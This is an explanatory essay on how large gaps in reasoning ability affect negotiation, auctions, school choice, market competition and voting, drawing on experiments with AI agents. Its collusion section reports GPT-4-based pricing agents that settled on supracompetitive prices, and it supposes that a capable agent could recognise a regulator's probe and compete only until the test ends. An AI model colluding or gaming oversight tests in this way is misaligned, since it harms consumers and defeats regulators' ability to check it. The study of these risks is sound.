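The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked everyone to rank their agents' four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

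Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. The rankings split 17 to 11 in favor of Opus, which could easily be chance. But the sample was so small that the split is also consistent with nearly four in five people in the wider population preferring Opus. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, so one unwanted item could outweigh a few dollars. In an ordinary market they would have even less information, because they would see only one outcome and not the price a better agent would have got.

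### Whether a weaker agent refuses a losing deal

A weaker agent that gets a smaller share of the gain suffers only limited harm, provided it turns down deals that lose money. Liang and Xu (2026) tested this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using 9,840 negotiations between language models. A seller who makes a product for $30 a unit bargains with a shop that resells it for $60, and only the shop knows whether to expect customers for about 80 units or about 40. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they fail. Liang and Xu told both sides how to calculate their profits and instructed them to reject any contract that would lose money.

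Liang and Xu used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. In these, the weakest tier made contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning made most of these contracts, GPT-4o-mini in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. The third model in the weakest tier, which does reason step by step, made them in 2.9%. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models with rivals from other providers, 3 of the 1,440 deals lost money, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

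GPT-4o-mini had done much better in Zhu and colleagues' earlier experiment, where it went over its buyer's budget only 0.36% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine models. This may be partly because it closed unusually few deals. But staying within a budget only requires comparing two numbers, whereas Liang and Xu's buyer had to estimate sales when demand was uncertain. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts in that experiment, the buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in on average. An agent's ability to refuse a bad deal therefore seems to depend on how hard the deal is to evaluate, which a stronger party may be able to influence.

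A buyer who doesn't know what something is worth can also overpay while staying within budget. Some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the price on the label.

### Skill, patience and the maker of the model

In theory, a better negotiator need not get a larger share. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining between two parties who both reason perfectly and take turns making offers. Suppose that a dollar gained one round later is worth 90 cents now to the buyer and 40 cents to the seller. Let x be the buyer's share of the total gain when she makes the offer, and y the seller's share when he does. Each will offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

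1 − x = 0.4y and 1 − y = 0.9x.

Solving these gives x ≈ 0.94. The buyer gets nearly everything because she can afford to wait, so patience works as leverage.

Language models follow this logic only partly. With these levels of patience, perfect reasoning would have given Liang and Xu's buyers about 91% of the gain, but buyers got 71% when the models bargained with copies of themselves. When the seller was the patient one, buyers got 40%, although the theory predicted 13%.

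Skill affected the split, but less than patience did, when Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 35% of the gain when GPT-5-mini was buying and 52% when GPT-5.2 was, a difference of 17 percentage points. Patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 points in the same pairs. But Liang and Xu told each side how patient the other was. Without that disclosure, a more capable party could hide its own impatience or work out the other side's.

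The provider of a model could matter as much as its capability. When the three strongest models bargained with one another, Google's kept 48% of the gain as a seller, while Alibaba's kept 27%. Swapping which provider's model was the seller shifted the division by 7 to 18 points, similar to the effect of the capability gap between the two OpenAI models. Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining style can override capability. But they didn't pair a top model with a weaker one from another provider, so they haven't shown that a weaker model can out-bargain a stronger one.

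These experiments are weak evidence of what would happen if the gap in capability were very wide. Anthropic's participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and the company didn't make the market especially competitive. Even the weaker agents could follow everything the other side wrote. The contracts in all three experiments consisted only of a price, or a price and a quantity, so a stronger agent could not hide a loss for the weaker side in complicated terms.

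### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

One way to protect people who bargain badly is to give them better agents. Another is to choose rules under which bargaining skill doesn't help. The simplest such rule is a fixed price. A shopper who faces a price she can't change only has to decide whether the item is worth that much to her, so the seller's skill at haggling doesn't help. Who sets the price still matters, because a seller who could estimate what each customer would pay might quote each a different price.

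Fixed prices also prevent some worthwhile deals. If the owner of the bicycle had posted a price of $90, the buyer who would have paid $80 would have walked away. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's valuation and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money.

A seller with several possible buyers can do better with an auction. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows what a bidder who values the item at 100 gains from three different bids, depending on the best bid from anyone else.

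| Best rival bid | She bids 80 | She bids 100 | She bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Wins, gains 40 | Wins, gains 40 | Wins, gains 40 |
| 90 | Loses, gains 0 | Wins, gains 10 | Wins, gains 10 |
| 110 | Loses, gains 0 | Loses, gains 0 | Wins, loses 10 |

Bidding 100 is never worse for her than bidding another amount. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so bidding less can only make her miss a worthwhile purchase, while bidding more can only make her overpay. She doesn't have to guess what her rivals will do. Economists call a rule like this strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting what she wants.

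An ordinary sealed auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, rewards guessing what others will bid. Suppose a bidder values an item at 100 and has one rival, who is equally likely to value it at any amount from 0 to 100. If both are shrewd, each bids half of what the item is worth to them, so she bids 50, wins and gains 50. A naive bidder who bid the full 100 would win but gain nothing. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their true values, she bids 100 and pays 50 on average, so she gains as much on average by bidding honestly as she would by bidding shrewdly in the ordinary auction.

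The protection is limited. A rival who could predict her bid of 100 could bid 99, leaving her with a gain of only 1. He would gain nothing in that auction, but he might want to weaken her for the next one.

### How Boston changed its school places

Boston used to assign children to public schools under a rule that rewarded families for ranking schools strategically. Families ranked the schools, and the city filled each school first with children who had ranked it first, then considered second choices if places remained, and so on. When more children wanted a school than it could take, the city gave the places to those with the highest priority there. A child who missed her first choice could find her second choice already full of children who had ranked it first.

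Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, give an example with three children and three schools, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar, with one place each. Rosa prefers Ash, then Birch, then Cedar, and her family ranks them honestly. She has the highest priority at Birch. Ben and Tom both like Birch best, but their families know that the city considers first choices before second choices. Ben's family puts Ash first, where he has priority over Rosa, and Tom's family puts Birch first. Both boys get those places, so only Cedar is left when the city considers Rosa's second choice.

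In 2005 Boston replaced this rule with one in which all places stay provisional until the end. Children apply to their first choice, and each school holds places for the applicants with the highest priority. Those it turns away apply to their next choice and can displace children who applied earlier but have lower priority. Rosa, turned away from Ash, now applies to Birch and displaces Tom, who goes to Cedar, his second choice. Ben still ends up at Ash. A child can't lose her place at the next school on her list by listing a popular one first, so no family can gain by misreporting its preferences.

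Pathak and Sönmez report that under the old rule, nearly 20% of pupils put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and 27% of those pupils got none of the schools they listed. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that many of the pupils left without a place could have got a school on their list by ranking the schools differently. According to Featherstone and Niederle (2016), a large number of laboratory experiments have found participants misreporting their preferences under the old rule.

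A parents' group with about 180 members had been teaching them how to rank schools strategically, and its leader opposed the change. The reason may be that, in Pathak and Sönmez's theory, if strategic families coordinate well, none of them does worse under the old rule than under the new one, and some do better at the expense of honest families.

Even in Pathak and Sönmez's model, some honest families do better under the old rule than under the reform, because the old rule lets them take places from other honest families who ranked the same school lower. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) finds that in large school systems where many children share the same priority, many honest families could prefer the old rule and many strategic families the new one. The reform made strategic skill unnecessary, but it is less clear that it helped less sophisticated families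 as a group.

### Where strategy-proof rules stop helping

These rules protect people who act separately, but a group can still gain by coordinating. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 100, 90 and 20. If they bid honestly, the seller gets 90. If the first pays the second to stay away, the price falls to 20 and the pair save 70, which they can share. The second bidder has no reason to break the agreement, because she would have to bid more than 100 to win. A seller who can't detect such agreements can therefore lose money even if each bidder would have bid honestly alone.

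Bidders also have to trust the auctioneer when the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, he can invent a third bid of 99 and keep the extra money, and the winner can't tell. A bidder who suspects this can no longer safely bid what the item is worth to her, and has to go back to guessing how much to bid. Publishing the bids doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the auctioneer can plant a bidder in the room. An auctioneer who could predict what people would pay might make almost as much this way as by reading their bids. He also learns from an honest bid what the item is worth to the bidder, which he could use the next time she wants to buy something.

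Finally, people need to know what they want. The leader of the Boston parents' group had asked the city to keep the old rule and spend more on helping parents make an informed choice. The new rule makes it safe for a family to state its preferences, but does not help the family find out which school would suit its child.

The problem is worse if another bidder knows what the item is worth. Suppose an oil field is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and an expert knows which. She bids against two outsiders, who each bid 50, the average value. If the field has oil, the expert bids 100, wins and pays 50, the second-highest bid. If it is empty, she bids nothing, and one of the outsiders pays 50 for a worthless field. The outsiders lose money whenever they win, so they would do better to stay away, like Akerlof's buyers.

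## Whether competition wears down a lead in capability

A buyer who haggles badly can still get a fair deal if several sellers want her business. But this competition protects her only if some of the rivals can offer roughly what the most capable seller offers.

Competition can usually wear down a firm's lead. A dominant firm's profits attract new firms, its rivals copy whatever works, and its customers look for substitutes, as the canners in Hayek's example did when tin became expensive. A leader in capability might stay ahead if its lead helped it pull further ahead, for example if a company's AI system did much of the research for the next one. It might also stay ahead if its rivals lacked the computing power to follow it, or if it kept its methods secret.

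### How long a difference in growth has to last

Suppose a company or country produces 10% of the world's output and doubles it every year, while everyone else's output doubles every two years. Every two years the leader's output grows fourfold and the others' twofold, so the ratio between them doubles. It starts at 1 to 9, and after t years it is

leader / rest = (1/9) × 2^(t/2).

The leader passes half of the total after about 6.3 years, when 2^(t/2) reaches 9, and 90% after about 12.7 years, when 2^(t/2) reaches 81.

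If the others can copy the leader well enough to grow as fast as it does, the leader's share stays at 10%, no matter how fast they all grow. The table shows its share in this case and three others.

| Year | Others match its growth from the start | Leader always grows faster | Others match its growth from year 4 | Others double yearly from year 4, leader every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
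| 4 | 10% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 8 | 10% | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 12 | 10% | 88% | 31% | 3% |

Imitation that starts late stops the lead from growing but doesn't shrink it. The lead shrinks only if the others grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China did for decades by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. People who disagree about whether competition wears down a lead therefore mostly disagree about how long differences in growth last.

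### From Standard Oil to the solar system

Goldstein and Salib expect such differences to fade. They point out that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owning most of a resource doesn't stop others from finding better ways to use it, and holding out for a higher price gives them a reason to invent a substitute. If a firm still ends up with too much market power, a democracy can break it up.

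Both firms lost market share to competitors, but slowly. Standard Oil's share of American refining had fallen from about 90% to roughly two-thirds by the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. U.S. Steel made about two-thirds of American steel when it was founded in 1901. It won its antitrust case in 1920, so no court broke it up, but its share still shrank over the following decades. The leader in the table reaches 90% in less than 13 years. Rival steelmakers could also buy much the same furnaces as U.S. Steel, so it had no lasting advantage in growth.

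The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever reaches resources in space first could take them, leaving control "concentrated among a tiny number of hands". Goldstein and Salib reply that trade would move these resources to whoever could use them best, regardless of who claimed them first. But the first owner would be paid for what she sold, so the wealth could stay concentrated. The argument from substitutes also looks weaker here. People can replace oil with other energy sources, but it is hard to see what would replace most of the energy and matter in the solar system.

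MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a case in which no trade would happen. If each side cares only about getting as many resources as possible, and not about when it gets them, any exchange that helps one side hurts the other. Goldstein and Salib again reply that the sides could specialise. If one studied propulsion and the other computing, both would get more out of what they own.

### Growth that depends on size

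In the example above, the leader grows faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives a reason why it might. If AI and robots could do nearly all human work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

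In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and use the same technology, the smaller reaches only 60 by the time the larger has doubled to 120, so the larger one's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 67%. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is at 100, and the larger one's share is 86%. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can apply only until some physical limit slows growth.

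Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely tend to grow together, more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest, and it might have to give up some income for a while, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly raise the United States' share above half.

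He finds imitation the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American system might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the gains. A government could ban such sales, but at great cost to its own companies. Forethought therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

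Secrecy might get easier, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. That would protect methods better than products, because a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own model on the answers another company's model gives.

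Davidson also considers a single company. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times, or once a month if its monopoly lasted nine months. He estimated that capital would at first take about a year to double, though he later added that he had come to find a much faster rate more plausible. He thinks a company is unlikely to be able to do this, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene before the company turned its industrial power into military power.

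### Equal ability and unequal results

A leader can pull away from rivals that are just as clever. The forum essay *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them malicious, that all need computing power. One gets slightly ahead and keeps using its lead to acquire a little more. It may foresee that this will ruin the society, but it has no reason to stop if others will suffer first. Capping computing power doesn't solve the problem, because the leader then gets its advantage from better data or from influence over whoever writes the rules.

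The essay assumes that each gain makes the next one easier, which is the point in dispute. If a second thousand computers adds less than the first thousand did, the minds that are behind can catch up. But the argument shows that roughly equal ability can't guarantee equal resources. It also gives equals a reason to agree on limits early, while none of them knows who would end up ahead.

### How AI leads have behaved so far

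The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks.

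This turnover has happened within a small group. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

Imitation is easier to see in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open model can count as having caught up while still scoring lower. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months.

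The gap averaged 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals almost seven months of progress. The real gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on tests that developers can't see in advance, and leading companies don't release everything they have.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports more recent lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the cyber frontier, while its earlier evaluation had found a gap of six to ten months. These figures don't show a clear trend, and by these measures the leaders are still about half a year ahead.

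Whether a half-year lead matters depends on what the customer wants. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Someone translating a letter therefore has alternatives to the leading company, but last year's model is much less help to someone bargaining against an opponent who has the newest one.

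The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If some ability doubles every year, a leader four months ahead has 26% more of it. If the ability doubles every month, the same four months make the leader 16 times as capable.

### Ten times the computing power

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether cleverness and copying can make up for this gap.

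Competitors can sometimes copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, and a company that learns of a new method may need three months to train a model with it, during which the leader makes further progress.

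Training a model on a stronger model's answers helps the weaker company more. Researchers used answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test and 62.1% on a science test, compared with 97.3% and 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8% on the science test. Epoch AI guesses that if a company has a tenth of the leader's computing power, this technique shrinks its disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it. A leader can stop rivals from training on its best model's answers by keeping that model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it.

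### Does AI research speed itself up?

The strongest reason to expect leads to grow is that a company can use its best AI to build the next one. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from doing this as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

Progress on the index has shown little sign of compounding so far. It roughly doubled in speed in April 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Since September 2024 the top score has risen in a straight line. This is weak evidence against feedback, because research may be getting harder and a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside it.

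The speedup from AI is difficult to measure directly. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the result doesn't show how much they help now. It is still a reason to distrust users' own estimates of the speedup, including those from people at AI companies.

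Faster coding also speeds up only part of research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Much of the remaining time goes on experiments, which need computing power, so feedback may favour the companies that already have the most computing power. Feedback widens a lead only to the extent that the leader has better tools than its rivals, and if the leader sells its best model, its rivals' researchers can use it too.

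### Rivals that learn not to compete

Even if several companies remain equally capable, customers benefit only if those companies compete. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $500 a day at a high price, and one could earn $900 by undercutting the other. The station that cuts its price gains an extra $2,800 if its rival takes a week to respond. If the rival's software responds within five minutes, the gain is only about $1.40, and then both stations earn less than before. When sellers notice and respond to price cuts faster, each therefore has less reason to cut prices, even if they never speak to each other.

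Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn this by themselves. The programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and learned from the profits. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopolist. With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high one. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which no real firm could afford to spend on live customers.

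Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other. They told the agents to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but the agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. The agents' written plans included concerns about price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the instructions included a reminder that a cheaper product usually sells more.

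Something similar can happen among traders who know more than the market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated informed traders that learned by trial and error. The traders held back as a group, which raised their profits and made prices less accurate. In some settings they did this by punishing any trader that traded too aggressively. In others they held back without punishment, because aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck and the traders gave up on them too soon.

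All of these are simulations. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Where only two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted it, but not if only one had.

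### What a competition authority could still detect

American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally allows a firm to match a rival's high price without an agreement. Investigators therefore look for messages, meetings and cartel members who will confess. When the US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, it could point to landlords who gave the company private data and received recommended rents from its software. If two pricing agents keep prices high because each works out that a price war would hurt it, they leave no such evidence.

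An authority could demand the software and repeat Calvano and colleagues' test by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the others respond. This should work on simple programs, but an agent that reasons well might recognise the test and compete until the test ended. The test would also miss cases like the one Dou and colleagues found, in which traders held back from competing without any threat of punishment.

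The authority doesn't have to understand the firms' reasoning if it can judge the results. Assad and colleagues detected the rise in margins from outside the firms by comparing stations that faced different competitors. Some remedies don't require proof of collusion. An authority can block mergers or make it easier for new firms to enter. A rule that lets sellers change prices only once a day would make undercutting worthwhile again, because the rival could not respond at once.

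These methods still depend on knowing what a competitive price would be. If firms of ordinary ability sell the same product elsewhere, the authority can use their costs and prices as a benchmark. If the only sellers are a few companies far ahead of everyone else, it has no benchmark and would have to rely largely on what those companies told it about their costs.

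## Counting votes and setting agendas when one participant reasons far better

A competition authority without a benchmark has only its own judgment to rely on when it assesses firms that know far more than it does. An election combines the judgments of many voters, whose mistakes can cancel out if they are independent.

### What Condorcet's theorem requires

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters choose independently and that each has the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, adding voters (keeping the number odd to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If p is below one half, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

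Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. Eleven of them produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. With 101, the chance is

Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. On average about 61 of them are right, and that number usually varies by only five or so.

How far to trust a particular result depends on the size of the lead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for independent voters who are each right with probability p. A majority with a lead of d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^d), however many people voted. If p is 0.6, a 51–50 majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single voter, and a majority with a lead of 17 is right about 99.9% of the time.

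### How many votes an expert is worth

An expert who is right 99.9% of the time therefore deserves about as much weight as 17 of these voters. The general rule is to weight each vote by

log(p / (1 − p)),

which comes to 0.405 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 6.91 for the expert. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that these weights give a group its best chance of being right. They assumed that the voters judge independently and that neither option is likelier to be correct at the outset.

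The 101 voters together have almost six times the expert's weight, and they overrule her whenever they split at least 60–41 against her. Alone, she errs once in 1,000 decisions, while their majority errs about once in 50. Combining her vote with those of the 101 mediocre voters in the weighted vote halves her error rate, to about once in 2,000.

Shapley and Grofman give a smaller example with two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is less often than either of the two better judges alone. If those two decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie by majority vote when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

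These weights also assume that the expert wants what the voters want. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that she wants them to choose wrongly and tells them the opposite of what she believes. Her advice is then right about 90% of the time, which makes it worth between five and six ordinary votes instead of 17. Even if she never made a mistake, her advice would be worth hardly any more, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about her honesty.

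### Voters who make the same mistakes

Now suppose the voters' mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always err together. The usual approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, treats n correlated votes as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two voters. The 101 voters now count as 101/11, or about nine. By this measure the expert outweighs them even if they all disagree with her. Recruiting more voters wouldn't change this, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10.

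The voters' independence matters far more here than the expert's skill. She could outweigh 101 independent voters who all disagreed with her only if she made no more than one mistake in about 600 quadrillion decisions, but she would need to be right only 98% of the time to outweigh the correlated voters.

The approximation can overstate the crowd's accuracy, because that accuracy depends on where the correlation comes from. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is as good a judge as they are, the correlation between two voters is the square of the chance that each one copies, so a correlation of 0.1 means each voter copies about 32% of the time. Each voter is then right 73% of the time when the leader is right but only 41% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority almost always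 sides with the leader. Overall, the majority of 101 such voters is right about 61% of the time, compared with 73% for nine independent voters.

Condorcet's guarantee holds only if the voters can outvote a mistaken leader. If each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes correctly with probability 0.6, then she votes correctly with probability 0.6(1 − π) when the leader is wrong. That is above one half only if π is below one sixth, which means the correlation between any two voters must be below 0.03. Karge gives the same limit for voters of this quality. An AI system that could change many people's opinions at once would be an opinion leader in this sense.

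Secret ballots stop people from copying one another's votes, but the votes still aren't independent, because voters read the same news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this in its discussion of shared causes. If the evidence that everyone sees is misleading, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Consulting several AI models helps less than consulting the same number of independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0%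 of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Cleverer weighting closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli gave the method the correct answers to learn from. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another panel of ten models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Models that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using models from different companies therefore helps, but their errors are still far from independent.

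### Why everyone gets one vote anyway

Condorcet's theorem treats an election as a search for a correct answer, but much of politics is about whose interests should count. A new road might save 60 people an hour a day and destroy the homes of 41 others. An engineer may know more about roads than all of them, but she wouldn't lose her home. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people without a vote are always at risk of having their interests overlooked. He also wanted to give educated people extra votes, so he didn't think protecting everyone's interests required equal votes.

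Equal votes also express equal standing. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions have to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A citizen whose vote counted for a seventeenth of her neighbour's would find it hard to see this as equal treatment, even if the resulting policies were good for her.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise does not confer authority, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost applies this idea to AI systems that govern. A doctor may know better than her patient which operation he needs, but that doesn't entitle her to operate without his consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund also argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the competent voters are, so the people excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. A very capable AI system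 with a long public record might weaken this second argument, but not the first, which already grants that the expert is right.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the best-known recent case for giving the knowledgeable more power. He compares voters to jurors, who owe a defendant attention to the evidence because the state will force their verdict on her. Elections also force policies on people, including children and everyone who voted the other way, so Brennan thinks these people have a right to competent decisions too. His argument is a serious reply to the argument from interests, because a badly informed voter may damage her own interests as well as other people's. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) gives Brennan's case some mathematical support. Under certain assumptions about how expertise varies, following the best judge is far more likely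 to be the optimal rule than a simple majority, especially in large groups.

The practical difficulty is deciding who counts as knowledgeable. Whoever writes the test can favour voters like themselves, and well-informed voters may share interests that other people don't. Brennan replies that democracy is open to abuse too, and that the two systems should be judged by which does better in practice. There is little evidence on this, because no modern country has given the most knowledgeable voters control.

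The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by guardians partly because no group had shown that it had enough knowledge and virtue. Rost points out that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge. That would not show that it had the virtue, and a one-in-ten doubt about the expert's motives was enough to remove two-thirds of her weight. Legislators can also get much of the gain in accuracy by asking an expert for advice without giving her any votes, as long as they can tell whether her past advice was good.

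### Whoever sets the agenda

So far the participants have only reported what they think. A participant who reasons much better can also gain by planning how the vote will go. Suppose three councillors have to choose what to build on an empty site.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Omar | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Lena | Clinic | Park | Library |

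Two of the three councillors prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each councillor's own preferences are consistent.

Lena chairs the council and decides the order of voting. She has the council choose first between the park and the library, then between the winner and the clinic. If everyone votes for the option they prefer each time, the park wins the first vote and the clinic, Lena's favourite, wins the second.

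Ana can stop this by looking ahead. The park would lose to the clinic in the second round, so she votes for the library in the first. The library then beats the clinic, and Lena ends up with the option she likes least. But if Lena expects the others to look ahead, she can put the park last on the agenda instead. The park would beat the library but lose to the clinic, so the first vote is in effect a choice between the park and the clinic. Omar votes for the clinic to avoid the park, and Lena gets the clinic, her first choice.

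| Option held back until last | Winner if everyone votes for what they like better each time | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Park | Park | Clinic |
| Library | Library | Park |
| Clinic | Clinic | Library |

Looking ahead therefore protects the other councillors only if the chair underestimates how far ahead they will look. A chair who can predict this can still choose the winner.

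The chair's power can grow greatly with more options. Richard McKelvey considered the case where policies differ in at least two respects, such as taxes and defence spending, and each voter prefers policies closer to her own ideal. He proved in 1976 that unless some policy is unbeatable by majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that nearly everybody dislikes.

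A person who sets the agenda can take nearly all of a group's money in two votes. Three people have $30 each, and the first sets the agenda. She proposes $40 for herself, $50 for the second person and nothing for the third, which passes because she and the second person vote for it. She then proposes $89 for herself, nothing for the second and $1 for the third, which passes with her vote and the third person's.

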